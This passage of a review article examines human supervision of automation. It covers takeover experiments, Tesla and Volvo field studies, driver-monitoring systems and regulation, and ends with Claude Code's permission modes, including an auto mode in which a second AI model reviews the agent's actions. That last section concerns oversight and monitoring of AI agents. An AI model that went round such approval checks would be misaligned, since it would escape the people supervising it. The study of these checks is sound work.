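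Readers can't check these figures from the paper, which doesn't list the 35 studies or give the measures of disagreement between them described in its methods section. Two studies it relies on, from 2018 and 2020, are missing from its references. The entry for Kaber and Endsley's 2004 article has the title of their 1999 article and the wrong journal. Two links in the references carry a tag showing that they came from ChatGPT. These problems suggest that nobody checked the references carefully, though they don't prove that the results are wrong.

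The confidence intervals for workload, performance and safety are also odd, because they all extend almost exactly 0.25 on either side of the average. The number of studies and the amount of variation usually differ from one outcome to another, so such a close match would be a surprising coincidence.

Even if the numbers are right, they do not measure what matters for choosing a level, because Johnson combined comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work. An improvement over manual work may only show that automation helps, whether or not it changes level. The pooled studies also included both adaptive and adaptable systems. Johnson reports that physiological and other state-based triggers worked best and performance triggers worst, but gives no figures for this.

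For these reasons, the individual experiments are better evidence than the pooled averages. Johnson's review is more useful for identifying what hasn't been studied. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two tested manual performance after people had used the automation. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support. Short spells of manual work can help people catch failures later in the same session, but whether they also preserve skills over months or years is largely untested.

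## Driving simulator and test-track experiments

Cars brought intermediate levels of automation to the general public. Adaptive cruise control, which went on sale in 1995, adjusts the car's speed. Partial automation also steers, and conditional automation lets drivers look away until the car signals them to take over. Researchers have compared these systems with manual driving in simulators and on test tracks, where they can stage dangerous failures with little risk. Most participants were ordinary drivers, who get far less training in supervising automation than pilots or nuclear plant operators.

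### Where spare attention goes

De Winter, Happee and colleagues reviewed the early experiments, most of which used simulators, in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (2014). They called driving "highly automated" if the car controlled both steering and speed, which includes what are now called partial and conditional automation. The first two rows of the table give their pooled averages, and the last row comes from a 2012 simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues.

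| Measure | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Steering and speed automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car (manual = 100) | 100 | 112 | 261 |
| Share of time spent using a DVD player | 2.6% | 4.0% | 32.5% |

The driver's role changes most when the car takes over the steering. Someone who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for other activities. Drivers using only adaptive cruise control still have to do this, but if the car also steers, they only have to monitor it and can stop watching the road.

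Drivers were more aware with automation in two experiments and less aware in a third. In a 2005 simulator experiment by Ma and Kaber, drivers with adaptive cruise control scored 83% on a freeze probe, compared with 68% for manual drivers. Military drivers looking for targets along the road spotted 47% of them when their vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39% when they drove it themselves. But in a small experiment that gave drivers something else to look at, they noticed sheep and police cars at the roadside less often with automation (63%) than without it (77%).

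De Winter and colleagues concluded that automation frees drivers' attention, and that their awareness depends on how they use that attention. Many drivers did other things when they had no reason to watch the road. In 2005, Omae and colleagues let 30 people ride in an automated car on a test track, and eight fell asleep despite being warned that the steering might fail.

Drivers who kept control of the steering were still slow to respond when the automated speed control failed. In a simulator, drivers took 1.59 seconds to respond to a slowing car ahead when the brakes of their adaptive cruise control system failed, compared with 0.81 seconds for manual drivers. This would be expected if people mainly notice faults in what they control themselves.

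It is less clear how much worse drivers do when the car steers as well as controlling its speed. In one simulator experiment, the collision rate with a hard-braking car was 43% when both steering and speed were automated and 22% with adaptive cruise control alone. In another, 25 of 44 people responded to a failure when both were automated, and 27 of 44 did with adaptive cruise control alone.

### Partial automation compared with manual driving

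*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pools comparisons of partial automation with manual driving from 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Nineteen studies used real cars and 22 used simulators. The table shows how much each outcome changed under partial automation, in standard deviations (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large).

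| Outcome | Change with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload, drivers' ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, bodily signals | +0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, mostly reaction times to a signal | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
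| Other activities, simulators | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Other activities, real cars | +0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The most reliable result is that drivers looked away from the road more. This held for glances at the instrument panel and elsewhere off the road, did not differ significantly between simulators and real cars, and showed no sign of publication bias.

The workload result seems to contradict the large drop in the 2014 review. The two differ partly because the earlier review also covered systems that drivers did not have to supervise, and its average used only drivers' ratings. The new average of almost zero also combines measures that point in opposite directions. Drivers rated their workload slightly lower with automation, while their slower reactions to a signal suggested that it was slightly higher. Biondi has argued elsewhere that slow reactions can also come from having too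 little to do. If so, the two measures may agree, and an average that treats them as opposites could hide a real drop in workload.

Drivers' ratings also depended on whether they had a second task. When drivers had the same extra task in both modes, they rated partial automation 0.58 standard deviations easier than manual driving. Without an extra task, the ratings did not differ significantly. Partial automation thus seems to make it easier to do something else while driving, which its designers don't want drivers to do.

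Individual studies disagree on nearly every outcome. In Banks and Stanton's 2016 experiment in real cars, the 32 drivers reported a higher workload with partial automation, perhaps because supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort. Stapel and colleagues found in 2019 that drivers used to such systems reported a lower workload, but newcomers did not. In a simulator experiment by He and colleagues, people with partial automation spent more time looking both at a distracting task and at clues to what other traffic was about to do.

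Researchers add to the confusion by classifying the same automation differently. The DVD experiment by Carsten and colleagues counts as highly automated driving in the 2014 review and as partial automation in the 2025 one. Partial automation requires drivers to monitor the road constantly, and drivers who spend a third of their time with a DVD player are not doing that.

Vasta and Biondi did not pool any measure of situation awareness. They think drivers who look away will find it harder to keep track of traffic, which is plausible, but they infer this from where people looked.

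### How a takeover experiment works

Researchers usually study takeovers with a sequence like this:

1. The car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else, such as reading on a tablet.
2. A hazard appears, such as a stationary car in the lane. In experiments on conditional automation, the car usually also sounds a warning, called a takeover request.
3. The clock starts. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car hits the hazard or reaches a point it cannot handle.
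4. The researchers record when the driver looks up at the road and when the driver's hands reach the wheel.
5. The takeover time ends at the first real steering or braking. A common rule is to stop the clock when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%.
6. The researchers then judge the quality of the manoeuvre, for example by how close the car came to the obstacle, how violently it braked or swerved, and whether the driver checked the mirrors.

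Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, inattentive drivers who got a warning 5 or 7 seconds ahead avoided a stationary obstacle. But drivers with 5 seconds were less likely than those with 7 to check their mirrors or look over their shoulders, and more likely to brake than to steer around the obstacle. On a busy motorway, skipping those checks or braking might cause a different crash.

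### What affects takeover time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The table shows how much takeover time changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study. The results for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

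| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| A warning by sound, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

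Drivers with more time to take over took longer to do so, mostly because they could check the mirrors and settle into position before acting. Takeover time therefore measures willingness to wait as well as ability to respond, and a slow average does not necessarily indicate danger.

Average takeover times were 2.14 seconds for partial automation and 2.80 seconds for conditional automation and above. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because experiments on conditional automation tend to give people longer warnings and more distracting tasks. But takeovers were still about half a second faster with partial automation after their statistical model adjusted for urgency and handheld devices. People who have been watching the road may need less time to work out what is happening. This comparison also calls for caution, because only 62 of the 520 averages came from partial automation and the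 experiments differed in many other ways.

Average takeover times also cannot show how much warning is enough. Crashes happen to the slowest drivers, and the averages leave out the worst failures because a driver who never responds has no takeover time. Earlier reviewers had suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, or that 10 seconds is adequate, but Zhang and colleagues declined to name a safe figure. Liang (2025) has since revisited how large a time budget is sufficient, which is hard to answer because drivers vary so widely.

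Much of the other research is on takeover warnings. De Winter and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of 189 studies on their design. Once a warning includes a sound or vibration, further refinements seem to save little time. Zhang and colleagues thought it would be more useful to prepare drivers better and give them more time.

### The Volvo test-track experiments

Under partial automation, the driver may have to take over without warning. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues used video to analyse second by second how the 76 drivers in the last two experiments responded (*Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, 2021).

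Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along a rural road near Gothenburg for half an hour, at up to 70 km/h. A second driver in the back seat simulated very reliable automation. The researchers told participants to supervise the car continuously, as they would in normal driving, and to step in whenever necessary. They also told them that the car had limitations and gave examples, including objects in the lane. In the third experiment, participants learned this in classroom training.

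The car displayed a reminder whenever a driver looked away too long or too often. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

After 30 minutes, drivers came upon an obstacle in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. They could first see it from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it, but the car ahead hid it again about 3 seconds later. That car began to swerve out of the lane with about 3.5 seconds to go, and a second later the obstacle was in full view. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

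Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle. The table shows how the crashes were distributed.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 |
| Obstacle was a bag | 46 | 13 |
| High trust in the automation | 46 | 21 |
| Medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

The reminders kept all but one of the 76 drivers looking at the road throughout the last two seconds. Even so, about half of those who crashed never tried to steer, and none braked. Most later said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, even though the researchers had told them it might not.

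The hands-on rule did not make drivers steer earlier. With groups this small, it could still have moderately changed the crash rate. A simple calculation from the table gives a range from about 17 percentage points lower to 25 points higher. Pipkorn and colleagues add that holding the wheel might help in other emergencies, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

Trust appears to matter much more. Drivers with high and low trust both first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle. But drivers with low trust typically steered 1.91 seconds before reaching it, and those with high trust only 1.10 seconds before. Both groups seem to have noticed that something was wrong, and the trusting drivers waited longer for the car to act.

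The researchers asked about trust only after the event, so a crash may have changed the answers. Someone who has just driven into a bag might explain it by saying that they trusted the car. None of the 76 drivers drove the route manually, so it is also unclear how many would have hit the obstacle without automation. Neither problem explains why so many drivers looked at an obstacle and did nothing.

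Victor and colleagues concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it needs an active driver who shares control. This is an argument against intermediate levels that leave the driver to monitor, but not against shared steering, which these experiments did not test.

### What gaze can and cannot show

In terms of the three parts of situation awareness, the drivers who crashed had perceived the obstacle but failed at projection, because they expected the car to avoid it. They would have scored nearly perfectly on an eye-tracking measure in the final seconds, but a freeze probe about what the car was about to do might have revealed the mistake.

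A driver who is reading a message cannot see a new obstacle, so the extra glances away from the road that Vasta and Biondi found are a cause for concern. Systems that monitor drivers' eyes can detect when a driver looks away, but they cannot determine whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what is about to happen.

Gaze over a longer period may be more useful. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, which was associated with a higher risk of crashing. This may have been an early sign that they were leaving the driving to the car.

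Other experiments also separate seeing from acting. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, reports that drivers using partial automation responded to hazards later and with smaller safety margins than manual drivers, but found little sign that they first looked at the hazards later. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people looked further ahead when the car did the steering. People who steer can predict where the car will go from their own movements, and those who are not steering may look further ahead to make up for losing that information, so looking further ahead does not necessarily show better anticipation.

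A warning can correct the false expectation by alerting the driver that the car cannot handle the situation alone. This may be why Gold's inattentive drivers avoided the obstacle while some of Volvo's attentive ones did not, although the two experiments differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. Conditional automation could therefore be easier to take over from than partial automation, even though its drivers pay less attention. But this works only if the car detects the problem, such as a bag in the road, in time to warn the driver.

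### Habit, real danger and rare failures

The experiments in the 2014 review lasted an hour on average and three hours at most, which is too short for drivers to form habits. In two experiments in real cars, only people who already had experience with partial automation turned more to other activities while using it, which suggests that habits matter. Experience may also teach drivers what their car cannot do. In a 2012 survey, people who had owned adaptive cruise control for longer knew more about its limitations.

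People may be less careful in a simulator because they can't get hurt. Vasta and Biondi found that partial automation greatly increased activities other than driving in simulators but had no clear effect on them in real cars. However, the simulator figure comes from only three groups of participants, and in most of the real cars a researcher was watching or phones were restricted. Simulators may therefore exaggerate distraction, and supervised drives on real roads may hide it.

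Many simulators also do not move. In a 2006 test-track experiment, when the car braked automatically, the force pushed drivers forward and they accidentally pressed the accelerator in 88% of cases. A fixed simulator could not have reproduced this. The Volvo track was more realistic, but it had no other traffic, and two researchers sat in the back.

Rare failures are the hardest to reproduce because drivers learn from the first one, as people did in the laboratory experiments. In a simulator experiment by Young in 2000, 16 of 44 people responded to an automation failure the first time and 36 of 44 the second time. Most of the 129 takeover studies tested the same people under several conditions, so this learning may have affected many of their results.

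The Volvo researchers avoided this problem by analysing a single surprise for each driver, but their drivers had covered at most 35 km before it happened. If a car needed help once every 10,000 km, a driver at 70 km/h would drive for an average of 143 hours before the first failure, and by then might have stopped expecting one.

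## Drivers and partial automation on public roads

People who own a car with partial automation may use it for years, so their habits have far longer to form than in any experiment. Researchers have studied these drivers by putting cameras in their cars, asking them questions and counting their crashes. In all of these studies, the drivers decided when to switch the automation on. They might do so because the road is empty or because they want to eat lunch. Either habit would make automated driving look different from manual driving even if the automation changed nothing.

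### Cameras in Tesla owners' cars

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an early study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that drivers stayed vigilant with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, which they used for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers found 8,729 "tricky situations" among 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the website Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. There were no slow responses or missed hazards.

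The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* argued that the study fell well short of showing that Autopilot was safe. A serious problem is that the researchers started from disengagements, most of which happen because a driver has noticed something and acted. A driver who was reading a message while Autopilot dealt with a merging lorry would not appear in the data.

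In a later MIT study, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) filmed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways and recorded where they looked. As soon as the owners switched Autopilot on, glances down and at the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both stayed high until shortly before the owners took over again.

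The timing helps separate two explanations of the out-of-the-loop problem. If fatigue were the main cause, drivers should have looked away more and more as the trip went on. A change within seconds suggests instead that they had decided the car needed less watching. They already owned the cars, so they may have decided this months earlier.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary conditions. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on, and fewer of them were related to driving. The most common were to the lap or the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate with longer glances at the road.

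CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) complained that headlines had treated this as proof that every Autopilot user becomes inattentive. The complaint is fair, because the centre screen in some Teslas also shows the car's speed and what Autopilot is doing, and a longer glance away is less risky on an empty road. The studies show that drivers looked at the road less, but not how many of them would have missed a hazard.

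Owners also differ a great deal from each other. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, a case study of Autopilot, filmed another 16 daily users for three days. Some mostly kept their hands on the wheel and others mostly did not, but this was unrelated to how much they looked at the road.

### Does distraction grow over a month?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has studied with MIT what happens to drivers who are new to partial automation. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. Analysts coded video of highway driving for distraction, defined as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for things.

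Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows how much of the time each group was distracted.

| Group | Weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
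| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first and second halves of the month. This is the main evidence that drivers become complacent over weeks, but it comes from little driving, as the last column shows. Group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in the second half and was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or roughly nine minutes among ten people. Group A's odds of driving with both hands off the wheel in the second half were 17 times higher with Pilot Assist than without it, but this estimate is based on about four minutes of hands-free driving and has a confidence interval of 3 to 88.

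Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) had already reported the same kind of growth in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, but they used an earlier version of group A's data, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The figures in the table do not support this for two of the groups over the whole month. With the figures weighted by hours, group A was distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it, and group B about 11% and 12%.

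Group C provides much better evidence, because its nine drivers used Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours. From the start, they were distracted about a third of the time when using it, roughly twice as often as when they drove manually, although the difference was statistically significant only in the first half of the month. These drivers drove more on highways than the others, had the newest software, and got training that emphasised the system's benefits. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may have made people relax sooner.

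Group C also drove for about 16 hours with adaptive cruise control alone, which controls only the car's speed. They were distracted 18.7% of the time in the first half and 17.9% in the second, much closer to manual driving than to Pilot Assist. Simulator experiments had found the same large increase in distraction when the car takes over the steering. This pattern fits the argument that people stay engaged when they have to keep acting, though Group C may also have saved Pilot Assist for the easiest stretches of road.

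### How drivers take over in traffic

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected a much larger dataset of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation switched off. About two-thirds involved the carmaker's own system and the rest openpilot, software that owners can add to their cars. Reviewers removed takeovers in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

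In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

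This result does not necessarily mean that the drivers reacted badly, because any driver who brakes for a slower car keeps closing on it until their own car has slowed enough. Wang and Zhou also did not compare these drivers with people who had been driving manually throughout. The result is most useful to engineers, because it implies that emergency braking has to stay ready during the handover.

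Wang and Zhou also modeled how hard drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the seconds before each takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the automation was closing on the car ahead faster than the model predicted a driver would. So at least some drivers were watching closely enough to notice that the car was not braking as they would. The cameras faced the road, so the clips do not show where drivers were looking. People who install openpilot may also be more attentive than most drivers.

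### What owners say

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems. All three groups said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving while using the automation. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports how many felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving:

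| System | Comfortable treating it as self-driving |
|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

People may feel comfortable doing something without actually doing it, and they may not report their own driving accurately. The users were also early adopters. But Claims Journal's *Many US Drivers Treat Partially Automated Cars as Self-Driving* (2022) reports that about 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had at some point switched off and refused to restart. Both systems do this to drivers who ignore repeated warnings, so many of these users had probably stopped paying attention for quite a while.

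Drivers have the same duty in all three systems, but how owners see that duty differed fourfold, which is a good reason not to expect the SAE level alone to predict behaviour. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and the version of ProPILOT Assist in the survey did not, which may explain part of the gap. The buyers and the advertising also differed.

### Crash rates and insurance claims

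Some distraction might be acceptable if partial automation made driving safer overall, but Tesla's favourable crash figures are not a fair comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, compared with about one per 700,000 miles for US drivers in general. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and less likely to brake by itself in an emergency. Drivers also tend to take over in difficult conditions, so those miles count as manual.

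A fairer comparison uses cars of the same model and age, with and without partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, made this comparison using insurance claims (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further benefit. BMWs with the warnings and braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but partial automation again brought no significant further reduction. In an earlier bulletin, HLDI had concluded from the Nissan data that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes.

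Claims data do not show what kind of road a crash happened on. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports, which do. At first the results for the Nissans seemed to favour partial automation:

| Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Highways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with emergency braking alone | 26% lower | 43% lower |
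| Lane departure crashes, compared with lane departure prevention alone | 25% lower | 31% lower |

ProPILOT Assist is meant for highways, and drivers seldom use it on slow roads. If it were preventing the crashes, the reductions should have been larger on highways (first column) than on slow roads (second column). They were larger on slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners must account for much of the difference. Headlights are one possible explanation, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones, and on highways the reduction in lane departure crashes grew to 43% after dark. For the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane departure crashes on any type of road.

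Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and there is none here that it causes them. The records show whether a car had the system but not whether the driver was using it, which makes any effect hard to see. Suppose drivers use it for 20% of their highway miles. If it prevented a quarter of the crashes they would have had in those miles, or caused a quarter more, their total highway crashes would change by only 5%, which a study of this kind could easily miss. The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better.

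US carmakers have to report serious crashes that happen while partial automation is in use or shortly after. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in these filings in November 2026. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is a Tesla system that is more capable than Autopilot but that drivers still have to supervise. Such reports help investigators find cases, but companies can redact them, and investigators cannot calculate a crash rate from them without the number of miles driven.

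### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with two kinds of sensor. One, in the steering wheel, detects either touch or a turning force. The other is a camera that tracks the driver's head or eyes. When the sensor detects no sign of attention for long enough, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings until the driver responds.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues studied how 14 drivers new to partial automation adapted to such warnings during a month with a Tesla Model 3 (*Finding windows of opportunity*, 2024). At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through the turning force they applied to the steering wheel. Its warnings began with a written message and a flashing blue light, which could last about 15 seconds. A short tone followed, usually with more tones within ten seconds. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down,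 and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The drivers got 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, about one every three miles. In 52% of the first-stage-only reminders that analysts could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually ended the warning by nudging the wheel, and sometimes they used a knee.

Over the month, the warnings taught drivers when they had to respond. First-stage reminders rose from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while longer sequences fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Around the first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The drivers also looked away more and did more things unrelated to driving.

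Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The drop therefore mostly reflects one person's behavior and is only weak evidence that the penalty works. The study also had no group without reminders, and drivers in such a group might have become even less attentive.

A nudge of the steering wheel is less likely to satisfy a system that monitors the driver with a camera. IIHS tested 14 partial automation systems in 2024 and rated 11 of them poor. In the testing described in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. Lexus Teammate gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16 seconds. Seven of the systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

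These ratings measure how the car responds. Even with quick alerts, drivers might only learn to glance up every few seconds. Cameras can probably reduce the time people spend looking at their phones, but nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track were already looking at the road.

Another approach is to give drivers something to do. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, which is close to shared control, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* draws on a survey in which owners watched a video of such a manoeuvre. The approach is worth testing with cameras in the cars, because a survey can measure only what owners believe they would do.

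### Recalls and monitoring rules

Regulators have mostly treated driver inattention as a design fault in the car. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found that Autopilot's checks might not prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update with stronger alerts. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and, according to testimony to the Oregon Legislature, immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked.

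In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), which reprints a Xinhua report, cites 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. The regulator was examining the automation's own driving, although a supervising driver was supposed to catch these mistakes.

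NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024 after two fatal crashes in which cars hit stationary vehicles at night. In January 2025 it began a more detailed engineering analysis, which covers about 129,000 Mustang Mach-Es. BlueCruise monitors drivers with a camera, so such an investigation can also test whether a camera is enough to keep them attentive.

From July 2026, EU law requires every new car to warn drivers who look away for too long, whether or not they are using automation. Above 50 km/h, the limit is 3.5 seconds. A separate United Nations regulation, which the EU applies to partial automation, requires a warning after five seconds at most. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for partial automation that would require cars to check drivers' hands and eyes from 2027.

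### Google's decision to skip the middle

Google could have sold partial automation before most carmakers did. In 2012 it let employees from outside the project commute in Lexus cars that drove themselves on highways. The employees promised to watch the road the whole time and knew that cameras were recording them. In its project report for October 2015, Google described one of them turning round at 65 mph to look in the back for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, told reporters in 2017 that the cameras had also recorded people putting on make-up and one person asleep. Google abandoned partial automation and decided to build cars that needed no driver.

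Google never published how many employees did these things or how often, so the evidence is anecdotal. It is still informative, because these employees had more reason than most people to behave. The later field trials support the concern about distraction, but they do not show that every design with a driver must fail. Google tried only one design, in which the driver had nothing to do but watch.

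The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Kusano and colleagues, in a 2025 paper from Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (confidence interval 39% to 99%). Waymo's own tally to September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed a 91% reduction. The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so the reduction would be smaller in a comparison with sober drivers in new cars. Even so, no study of partial automation has found a reduction close to this size.

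Google removed the driver, which solved the problem of inattentive supervisors, but the public had to wait eight years to use its driverless cars, and then only in one area. Meanwhile, carmakers sold partial automation to millions of people. Whether Google's choice was better for safety overall depends on how those partially automated cars affected crash rates, and the claims and police data cannot settle that.

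Conditional automation, the level above partial automation, has attracted few buyers. Honda leased 100 cars with it in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. In January 2026, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class because demand was weak and costs were high. China, by contrast, approved its first two models in December 2025, for limited stretches of road in Chongqing and Beijing. Because so few of these cars are in use, there is hardly any public evidence on how well their drivers respond to takeover requests.

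Tesla first sold automation that a driver had to supervise, and it is now removing the driver. On September 3, 2026, it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) followed in October, after a petition alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding near schools.

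## How people supervise AI agents at different approval levels

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or using a web browser. As with partial automation in cars, the agent does most of the work and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. But users of agents can often choose how closely to supervise, from approving every action to checking the result at the end.

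### Consent, veto and report in a coding agent

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes that determine what it may do without asking. The table matches the main modes, as Anthropic describes them, to three of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 levels of automation: acting only with consent (level 5), acting unless vetoed (level 6), and acting first and then reporting (level 7).

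| Mode | What the agent does | Nearest older level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network | Consent |
| Plan | Researches and proposes a plan, but edits nothing until the user approves it | Consent, once for the whole plan |
| Accept edits | Edits project files without asking, but still asks about most other commands | Report for edits, consent for the rest |
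| Auto | Acts without routine requests for approval while a second AI model reviews its actions | Report |
| Bypass permissions | Acts without asking, with a few exceptions | Report |

No mode quite matches the veto level. A user can interrupt Claude Code at any moment, but unlike the veto aid in one of the space capsule experiments, Claude Code does not wait before acting, so a command may finish before the user has read it.

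Auto mode fits the older scales badly because they divide each decision between one person and one computer, while in auto mode a second computer does the approving instead of the person. Users can also switch modes mid-task with a keystroke, which makes this adaptable automation.

### Levels named after the user's role

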